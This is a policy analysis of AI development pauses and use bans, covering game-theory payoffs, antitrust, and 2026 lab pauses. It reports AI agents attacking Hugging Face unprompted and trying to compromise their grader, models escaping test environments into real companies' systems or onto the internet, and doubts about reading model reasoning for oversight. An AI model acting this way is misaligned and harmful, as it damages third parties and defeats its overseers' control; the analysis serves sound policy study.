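Without face recognition, San Francisco's police may solve fewer robberies. That loss is the same whether or not the police in neighbouring Daly City use the software. By contrast, a laboratory that stops training keeps its place if its rivals stop too, but if they continue, its customers and researchers may leave for a company with a better model. A state that halts development alone may also worry about its military security.

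### A game with two players

Suppose two laboratories, or two states, must each choose between pausing and racing without knowing the other's choice. The invented numbers below show what each outcome is worth to the party choosing.

| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Both parties do better if both pause than if both race, and each does worst if it pauses alone. Each party's best choice depends on whether the payoff from racing alone is 3 or 5.

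If racing is worth 3 when the other party pauses and 2 when it races, and pausing is worth 4 and 0 in the same cases, the better choice depends on the probability p that the other party pauses. Pausing is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means the other party is more than two-thirds likely to pause. At a probability of 50 percent, pausing is worth 2 and racing 2.5, while at 80 percent, pausing is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8.

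If racing alone is worth 5, racing is worth 2 + 3p on average, where p is the probability that the other party pauses. Pausing is worth 4p, which is less for every p, so racing is better even for someone who is certain that the other party will pause. If both reason this way, both race and each gets 2, when each could have had 4 if both had paused.

Game theorists call the first situation a stag hunt and the second a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, inspections can be enough, because each party wants to pause once it is confident that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, that confidence makes cheating more attractive, so the agreement must also penalize violations. A penalty worth 2 would reduce the value of racing alone from 5 to 3, and the two-thirds threshold would apply again.

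Beliefs about risk help determine which game the parties are playing. Suppose sole control of the most capable AI is worth 6, a catastrophe is worth 0, and the other numbers in the table stay the same. Someone who thinks a lone racer has a one in six chance of causing a catastrophe values racing alone at 5, while someone who puts the chance at one in two values it at 3. The boundary between the two games is a one in three chance, which makes racing alone worth 4. Two governments that want the same things could therefore make opposite choices because their scientific advisers disagree about the risk.

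In his November essay, Amodei wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that he believes people can build it safely. Someone with those beliefs has a lot to fear from pausing alone and less to fear from racing. Their situation is close to a prisoner's dilemma, and they can consistently support a joint slowdown while refusing to halt alone for long.

More extreme beliefs about the risk or the pace of progress change the incentives. If catastrophe is almost certain whoever builds the technology, racing is worth about as little as pausing alone, and all that matters is whether a pause would persuade the other side to stop. If progress is slow and any lead soon disappears, a side that pauses alone loses little by waiting.

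How much a city gains from banning face recognition depends little on what its neighbours do. If the council values a ban at 3 and no ban at 2, and the neighbours' choices change neither number, it should adopt the ban whatever they do.

### Virginia's reversal and the vendors' pauses

Use bans can still come under pressure, usually from within the place that adopted them. New Orleans loosened its ban during a surge in violent crime, and Virginia replaced its ban after a year.

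From 1 July 2021, a Virginia law barred local and campus police, but not state police, from buying or using face recognition unless a state law expressly authorised it. On 1 July 2022, a new law authorised local police to use it for listed purposes, such as identifying a suspect, a crime victim or a missing person. The software must identify people correctly at least 98 percent of the time in a federal test. Police may not use it to follow someone through public places in real time or use a match to establish probable cause for a warrant.

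Supporters of the change argued that the technology helped to solve crimes, and did not need to claim that Maryland was getting ahead. The first law had also allowed face recognition once the legislature set terms for it, and in practice it worked as a one-year moratorium.

Virginia could also recover some of what it had lost. Once the new law took effect, a detective could run a search on a photograph from the previous year if the case was still open and the search was for one of the law's permitted purposes. A laboratory that resumes training after a year cannot regain its position as easily, because its rivals will have used the year to improve their own models.

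Companies that sell face recognition do have competitors. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed its use. Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia kept selling, so police departments could still buy the software. The three companies that paused risked little because police face recognition was a small part of their business, whereas a frontier laboratory that stops training puts its main product at risk.

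A ban that applies to buyers avoids this problem. Portland bars its bureaus from acquiring face recognition from any vendor, so no supplier gains by ignoring the rule.

### Uses that help one side defeat another

Some uses of AI do have competitive value, and a party that gives them up alone can lose as much as one that halts development alone. Military use is the clearest example. A drone that can choose its own target can continue an attack after jamming cuts its radio link to the pilot. An army that gives up such drones while its enemy keeps them may lose ground and soldiers. The numbers in the table could apply to that army's choice as well as to a laboratory's.

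In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia among the three against. The 166 states in favor were voting only for talks, which is easier than giving up a weapon.

Rivals have found it easier to agree to restrict uses of AI that offer little advantage. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither announced any inspections. Each government has its own reasons to keep a person in charge of its nuclear weapons, whatever the other does. In that respect, this restriction resembles the city's choice more than the laboratory's.

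Commercial uses fall somewhere between the two. An insurer that stops using AI to set prices may lose its most profitable customers to companies that continue. A regulator can remove that disadvantage by binding every insurer in the market, as Portland did with its shops, but no regulator has authority over both the American and Chinese armies. The disadvantage of complying alone therefore depends on how much the activity helps one party against another and whether anyone can bind them all. Face recognition gives one police force little advantage over another. Frontier training gives a large advantage, and governments can bind developers only within their own borders.

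### One company's pledge and four pauses

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

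A company with a long lead can stop for a while and still be ahead. Stopping would set a company back most in a close race, and the new policy no longer includes a promise to pause in that case. But a close race is also when a company has the strongest incentive to cut corners on safety. If every laboratory adopted the same condition, none would promise to stop when several were about equally advanced.

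OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless paused some of their work that year. OpenAI acted first, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 18 August it announced that it had paused the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, adds that OpenAI slowed its broader development and paused work on Astra, its next model.

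Anthropic followed on 31 August. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks because of two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic's announcement described a more limited pause, covering higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and cybersecurity evaluations by outsiders.

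Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Press Trust of India dated that incident to 20 September. The pause also covered evaluations of those models and any use of them with tools such as a web browser. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead attributed the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

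On 30 November, Amodei announced the fourth pause, which did not follow an incident. Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. He said the company wanted to strengthen its security and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). WPXI reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei also announced a short waiting period before Anthropic uses a significantly stronger model in its research.

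Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months, WPXI reports. A six-week pause would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. A pause also gives up more progress when development is faster. The evaluation group METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week pause gives up as much progress as a 12-week pause would have a year earlier.

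Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. But the shares had been trading for only 11 days, and it is impossible to separate the effect of the delay from that of other news using one day's price change.

Lotz notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. Their pauses are weak evidence of how much a long halt would hurt a company, because they were short and covered only some of each company's work. The two companies also paused within weeks of each other in the late summer, so each had less to fear from the other.

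A company that pauses alone might influence its competitors. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, pausing alone has some value, because it makes a rival more likely to pause next time. He admits that this influence works best for a leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His evidence is his own experience with recruitment, and a halt to training would set a competitor back far more than most of the practices that recruits ask about.

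### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Both laboratories do best in the game if they pause together, the outcome worth 4 in the table, but American competition law makes a private agreement to do so risky. The Sherman Act forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight warns that a court could regard a pacing agreement as competitors restricting output or slowing innovation, and that an existing law on joint research offers only partial protection. A laboratory that slows down on its own avoids this legal risk but gets the outcome worth 0.

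The first lawsuit came in September. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports that four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, when the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly supported Amodei's first essay, and that slower progress will reduce what subscribers get for their money. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down individually and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. The court may have to decide whether public statements of support amount to an agreement.

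Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

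Competition officials from both parties were sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under Biden, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

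Their answer is more convincing for some kinds of cooperation than for others. In 2014, the two agencies told companies that they could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. Laboratories could use that statement as a model for exchanging test methods or warnings about dangerous behaviour. Mondaq points out that the statement does not settle whether laboratories may agree on the pace of development or on release dates. According to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors in November whether such an agreement needs special protection.

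Lawyers disagree about how a court would treat a slowdown. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. He thinks the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which lets competitors accept a restriction that a legitimate joint project needs, would protect such agreements. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, replies that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. He thinks the laboratories should have emphasised shared safety protocols, with slower releases only as a consequence.

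European carmakers cooperated on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion for that agreement. AI laboratories that agreed on the same minimum safeguards would face less legal risk than laboratories that promised one another not to exceed them.

A statute limiting training would largely avoid the problem, since each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its competitors. The objection that the leading companies might benefit from the rule would still apply.

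### Who gains from a slowdown

Ferguson's "moat" is a barrier that keeps new competitors away from established companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, went further, calling Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and their request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. According to aicentral, a company could gain an advantage by helping to set a safety threshold, because this gives it some influence over whether and when a competitor's model can reach the market.

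Whether the leading companies gain depends on how the rule works. A fixed ceiling at today's frontier would stop the leaders first and erode their advantage, since smaller companies could keep improving until they reached it. A licence that requires expensive tests would favour companies that can easily pay for them. An agreement that slowed everyone equally would preserve the companies' current ranking. Amodei (2026) promised something close to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

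His critics have good reason to examine that promise, but a rule can be justified even if a company profits from it. Aircraft safety standards make it harder to start an aircraft company, but they also benefit passengers. Legislators could limit incumbents' advantage by keeping them from writing the thresholds and by paying for smaller developers' tests.

### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

Neither government responded to Amodei's September essay by offering to slow down. The next day, Trump played down calls for his administration to step in, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that he also called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". For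 someone who believes both statements, racing alone has high value and little risk, so racing is the better choice even if China is certain to pause.

Chinese officials objected to the terms of the proposal. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei had asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China Daily, also state-run, compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

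Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wanted China's help with safety while restricting China's access to computing power. A joint pause with those restrictions in place would preserve an American lead, so China would gain less by accepting it. But an American president would find a pause harder to defend without the restrictions, because China would have more chips and could catch up sooner if it broke the agreement.

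Chinese officials still support some controls on AI. Xi has called for a global governance framework, and the head of China's Ministry of State Security wrote in favour of a system for managing AI's security risks. In late September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could help them respond to an accident, but it does not limit either country's training of AI models.

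### How long a joint pause could last

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long each government would find a pause worthwhile after both had agreed to it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. American agencies accuse Chinese developers of using one form of diffusion, distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

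Diffusion slows down as the follower catches up, because it has less left to copy. In Gan's example it closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. With a gap of 100 points, diffusion contributes 10.6 points in a month. When the gap has shrunk to 50, it contributes 5.3. A simplified version, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, gives this formula:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / d

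Here d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader stops is u. The larger u is, the longer a halted leader stays ahead relative to its original lead. In the full example, diffusion provides 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, and the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead.

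This gives a leader some room to pause alone. In the model, a 12-month unilateral pause with continued safety research reduces the probability of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent. That result assumes that the first country to complete the transition to highly capable AI ends the danger from the other country. If the follower's development stays dangerous until it also completes the transition, the probability is 99 percent without a pause and 94 percent with one.

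In a joint pause, both countries stop capability research, so the gap between them stays the same. But Gan assumes that their computing power continues to double every six months. A follower that broke out later would have more chips and catch up faster, so the response window shrinks even though neither country's models have improved. Gan counts the window from the start of the breakout and subtracts the time the other country needs to restart, which the main example sets to zero. Any delay in detecting the breakout uses up part of the window.

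The governments' choice is a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it breaks out without an answer, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If inspectors detect a breakout in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely detection reaches q in this equation:

3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q = 2.5

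The solution is about 32 percent. Inspectors can reach it with little monitoring if they have a year to find the breakout, but they need more monitoring if they have six months. Gan measures monitoring by the average number of findings per month it would produce during a breakout, and assumes each country pays 27 times that number.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings per month needed | Value of complying after monitoring costs |
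|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Each country would get a payoff of 1.0 from racing without an agreement. Complying is worth slightly more than that at month 18 but clearly less at month 24. The two are equal at month 18.9, when the response window has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but each country would prefer to race without an agreement.

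Gan then tests ways to extend the agreement. One is a treaty that requires the follower to match the leader's safety research, with inspectors checking that it does. This makes compliance safer and more valuable, so both countries will pay for more monitoring, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. By then, the planned 36-month pause is so near its end that development would resume before a breakout could succeed.

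Other changes shorten the agreement or prevent it. Cooperation ends at month 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart after detecting a breakout, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree. They also never agree if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, because the follower could then close the six-month gap in 4.4 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would let countries this closely matched begin an agreement.

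The follower may also refuse because it expects to lose a race. If the leader would win 55 percent of the contested control, rather than half, the follower gains less from cooperation, which then ends at month 10.8. This bears on Lee's question about chips. In the model, hardware restrictions help an agreement last by lengthening the time a follower needs to catch up. But if they also increase the share of control the leader would win in a race, they make the follower less willing to keep the agreement.

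These dates rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan assumed the payoffs, the growth of computing power and the cost of monitoring, and took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. The direction of the main result is more reliable than the exact month, because it depends only on computing power growing and a follower being able to use it.

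The threat to resume development is not always credible. In Gan's main example, a race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. When he checks the result using the 80 percent risk from his simulations, the leader would rather let the follower get ahead than join the race. The follower can foresee this, so at first no amount of monitoring deters it from breaking the pause. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough to make the threat credible, but cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4. Governments that fear AI more want a pause more, but they can also be less willing to punish a violation by resuming development.

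Even when the threat is credible, a breakout may well succeed. At the minimum level of monitoring, a government that cheated would have a 68 percent chance of escaping timely detection. The agreement depends on that government deciding that the gamble isn't worthwhile. One that overestimated its ability to hide, or valued a lead more than Gan assumes, might take it. Limiting the chance of success to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, because it requires 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), compared with 0.38 in the main example. Even at the start of the pause, that much monitoring would cost each country about 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

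The response window shrinks because computing power grows, so a treaty could also slow that growth. If neither country's computing power grew during the pause, a follower would need as long to catch up after breaking out in the second year as on the first day. The hardwired pause is meant to prevent this growth by halting production of chips that can train frontier models. Governments would have to control chip factories as well as laboratories, and each would give up chips it could have used if the agreement failed.

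## Can one kind of moratorium do the work of the other?

If a government could prevent every serious harm from AI by restricting its uses, it would not need to halt development. Some writers think this is possible, but some campaigners think use restrictions miss the worst dangers and governments have to restrict development. The events of 2026 allow a partial test of both views.

### The argument for restricting only uses

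Raus (2026) argues in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* that governments should regulate what AI systems do and not restrict their capabilities. He was responding to Senator Sanders's call for a federal ban on superintelligence and to a similar proposal from the British MP Alex Sobel.

Raus argues that harm comes from conduct, such as fraud, hacking or a breach of privacy, so a model that could do these things but never does them harms nobody. He says American law already forbids most of this conduct, and legislators need only add narrow rules to fill the gaps. He also argues that capable models do good, for example by helping companies defend their networks, and that developers such as China's DeepSeek would continue even if American developers stopped. He concludes that governments should enforce the law against harmful conduct and let models improve.

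Stoica (2026), in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, draws a comparison with criminal law, under which nobody goes to prison for being strong enough to commit murder. But the threat of punishment discourages many people who could commit a crime. A model has no money or freedom to lose, so a penalty can influence it only through the people who build or run it. The law also restricts some capabilities in advance. Most people, for example, may not keep explosives at home, however peaceful their intentions.

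Defenders of this position can add that published models are easy to copy and share, so a rule about models would mainly restrain people who choose to follow it. This is a good objection to rules that take effect after publication, but it is also a reason to act earlier, while only the developer has the model.

### The argument for restricting development

ControlAI, a London campaign group that supports Sobel's proposal, says that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide and that restricting deployment is not enough.

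This position assumes that a model can cause harm before any customer uses it. Developers run their models during training, in tests and in their own research, and a sufficiently capable model could escape or do damage at any of these stages. The position also assumes that some of this damage would be irreversible, so a penalty afterwards would come too late.

ControlAI's supporters also worry about the race itself. A company trying to stay ahead has a reason to cut corners on safety, and a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack before that happens. Such a war could start even if every AI system behaved as its developers intended, and rules about customers' uses would not prevent it.

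The premise about irreversible damage is the hardest to test, because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe and experts disagree about how likely one is. Some evidence now supports the premise that harm can come before any permitted use.

### The incidents of July 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an internal evaluation of their cybersecurity skills. According to Amodei, as summarised in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026), the agents attacked targets without instructions to do so and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably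 responsible.

Anthropic disclosed breaches of its own on 30 July. Its Claude models had entered the systems of three real companies, in one case after breaking out of a supposedly sealed test environment, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April and that Anthropic had misconfigured them. The UK's AI Security Institute has since documented more unauthorised online actions by both companies' models.

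These incidents are a problem for Raus's argument. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face shows that businesses need access to the latest defensive technology, but his main remedy, enforcing existing law, does not fit the case well. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer system without permission. If nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to attack Hugging Face, prosecutors would have trouble finding a person who had committed that crime.

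Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI for negligence, and compensation might be an adequate remedy for damage on that scale. It would be less adequate for the incident Amodei fears. He wrote in September that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei heads a company that builds such models, and he presented this forecast as a worry rather than a measured probability.

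A defender of Raus could reply that testing a model is also a way of using it. A legislature could then forbid developers to test a model's hacking skills on any computer connected to the internet, and call this a restriction on use. But the rule would apply to laboratories before they release a model, and inspectors would have to know what happened inside those laboratories. It would therefore have most of the practical difficulties of regulating development.

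*How Should AI Be Regulated?*, an article by a legal scholar in Homeland Security News Wire, avoids the dispute over what counts as use. The scholar would start with the interests that AI can threaten, including privacy, equality and safety, and give duties to whichever companies and people can protect them. This approach covers both of the article's examples: the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which were still being tested, and the death of a 14-year-old boy who had heavily used a role-playing chatbot that was already on sale.

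Rules about customers also have limits once a model is released. Digital Trends cites a Washington Post report that militants in northern Yemen used Claude to help write software to steer missiles and rockets. They failed to develop the weapons. A ban on this use would hardly have deterred people already fighting a war. Claude refused many of their requests because Anthropic had built safeguards into it, though some requests got through.

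### Whether better containment would have been enough

The incidents do not by themselves justify a halt. In the cybersecurity tests, developers were asking models to attack something, so they had good reason to build strong barriers around the targets. If Anthropic had configured its tests correctly, its models might never have reached the three companies. A law could require secure test environments and independent checks of them while allowing developers to continue training.

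Both companies have since spent heavily on security. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to securing its systems. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It now also trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, UA.News reports. The number of repairs suggests that containment could have been improved a lot before anyone needed to consider a halt.

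There is evidence on the other side too. In September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI model got around security safeguards and reached the internet, even though OpenAI knew about the danger by then. The company delayed training its most powerful models as a result. Containment also depends on noticing when a model tries to escape. Developers do this partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warns that this may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down.

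Better containment would probably have prevented the July incidents, but it is less certain to keep working as models improve. A test environment also cannot prevent a state from attacking a rival that is about to gain a decisive advantage.

A containment requirement is a rule about development, because it binds the developer before anyone else can use the model. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht supports a broader version of this approach, aimed at the companies that build AI and at whoever controls the data, computing power and models. He thinks product rules work badly for a technology that affects so many parts of life at once. For instance, a court that awards damages for one injury does not reduce them even if the same system has helped thousands of other people.

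### Face recognition during a halt on training

A halt to frontier training would leave every existing surveillance system running. It would probably not stop anyone from building new ones either, because face recognition takes very little compute to train.

*ArcFace* (2019), by Deng, Guo and colleagues, describes a face recognition method that many later systems have used. The researchers trained their models on four graphics processors, in 180,000 steps of 512 images each. Their largest network needs roughly 24 billion operations to process an image. Training takes about three times as many. That gives an estimate of the total:

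180,000 × 512 × 72 billion ≈ 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, one chip could do this in about five hours. The lower threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, 10²² FLOP, is about 1,400 times as much compute, and a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about 70 million times as much. Newer face recognition systems may use more compute than ArcFace, but a system that used a hundred times as much would still need no approval under the draft.

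Lowering the threshold enough to cover ArcFace would make the rule almost impossible to enforce. A home gaming computer performing 3 × 10¹³ useful operations per second could finish the training in under three days. Inspectors would have to monitor millions of these computers, most of them running games.

Limiting compute is also the wrong way to protect people's anonymity. Clearview AI is intrusive mainly because of its huge collection of photographs. A regulator can restrict the collecting of photographs, the cameras or the searches, none of which depends on the size of a training run.

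A halt on development could still prevent some future forms of surveillance. Suppose a police force wanted one AI system to watch thousands of cameras, follow everyone who met a certain journalist and write a daily report on each of them. If today's models were too unreliable for this, a halt would keep the system from becoming practical. But it would not protect people from surveillance that existing models already make possible, such as face matching by police.

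### Using AI to build better AI

A restriction on use can slow development if it takes away a developer's customers, because sales help pay for the next model. The restriction would have to cover a large share of uses to have much effect. San Francisco's ban on face recognition, for example, has no noticeable effect on a frontier laboratory's income. Even under a broad restriction, a developer with patient investors or military funding could continue without the sales.

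A moratorium on use slows development much more directly if the restricted use is AI research itself. Introducing an article by the Institute for Progress, the economics writer Noah Smith said the biggest question in the debate about pacing is whether anyone should curb the use of AI to design better AI. Such a rule has the form of a use moratorium, since it names a user and a purpose, but its aim is to slow the arrival of more capable models.

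Türk's request to limit recursive self-improvement leaves open how much AI assistance is too much. According to Scientific American, Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code the company merges into its systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. If Türk's limit covered ordinary programming help, Anthropic would have to reorganise most of its engineering. A limit only on models that build their successors without human help would change nothing for now, because models cannot yet do that, according to The Straits Times.

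The amount of code probably overstates how much a strict limit would slow development, since eight times as much code does not make a model eight times better. METR found that speed at Anthropic had nearly doubled, which The Straits Times attributes to help from AI. If that is right, a company that gave up all AI assistance would progress at a little over half its current speed.

Türk also asked for ways to detect dangerous behaviour. The Tribune reports that he wants independent experts to have access to models, documentation and test environments, companies to be required to report serious incidents involving agents, and an independent body to be able to investigate those incidents immediately. These measures would help after an attack like the one on Hugging Face. They would be less useful for enforcing a limit on self-improvement, because a company can break that limit without any incident.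 To detect a breach, an investigator would need to read the records of the company's everyday research.

### Waiting periods of 14, 60 and 90 days

Amodei's proposals are more exact. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier", as Lotz quotes it, before using the model in research to make future models more capable. Staff may use it immediately for safety, security and compliance work. The company may lengthen the wait. Amodei also proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, with similar, narrow exceptions.

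A 14-day wait costs much less than stopping research for 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. They lose only the extra help that the new one would have given them. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one does, the loss is:

days lost = length of the wait × (1 − 1/*s*)

The next table applies this formula to a new model that makes research 25 percent faster and to one that makes it twice as fast. It also gives the most times a year that one model could help build the next, even if training took no time.

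| Wait | Most generations per year | Days lost if research is 25% faster | Days lost if research is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 2.8 | 7 |
| 60 days | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| 90 days | 4 | 18 | 45 |

A 14-day wait allows about 26 generations of models a year, far more than frontier developers release, so it barely slows them at present. It would matter if AI made the cycle of research and training much shorter. Amodei says that a wait would prevent self-improvement "from accelerating out of control", and a cap on the number of generations partly supports that claim. But the cap does not limit how much better each generation is, and four very large improvements in a year could be more dangerous than 20 small ones.

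Developers lose more by waiting when a new model would help them more. A wait is therefore a convenient precaution while AI contributes little to research, but developers will be most tempted to cheat once it contributes a lot, which is when the rule matters most.

Outsiders cannot see whether Anthropic keeps its promise, because the new model runs on the company's own computers and the records of who used it stay there too. Under an agreement made in October, METR assesses the company's models and safety practices. Amodei wants such evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Mowshowitz thinks the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

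Even with complete records, an evaluator would have to judge what the work was for. An engineer who asks the new model to repair a data pipeline may be helping a safety project, a new training run or both. Some safety research also makes models more capable. Researchers worked on training models from human feedback partly to make them behave as people intended, and the technique also helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

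A waiting period required by law would give an agency the power to demand records and punish violations, which Anthropic's promise does not. The agency would still need to define a "significantly" stronger model. If it set the line at a 10 percent improvement on some test, a developer could make a series of 9 percent improvements and never have to wait. To prevent this, the agency could compare each new model with the last one that had completed a waiting period, so that small improvements would add up. The agency would also need to cover partly trained models, because if the wait began only when training ended, a developer could use an unfinished version before then.

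### A limit on superintelligence

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), their reason is that humans could lose control of even a system with exactly the goals its developers intended, if it were too far ahead of them. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

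Developers would need adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. The conditions for crossing the first threshold would concern whether people can monitor what a model is doing. Each threshold would place developers under a moratorium on more capable models, which would end for each developer once it met the conditions.

To measure capability, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity describes how well a language model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the score depends on *p*, the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

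log-perplexity = −average of log *p*

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 as skills in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

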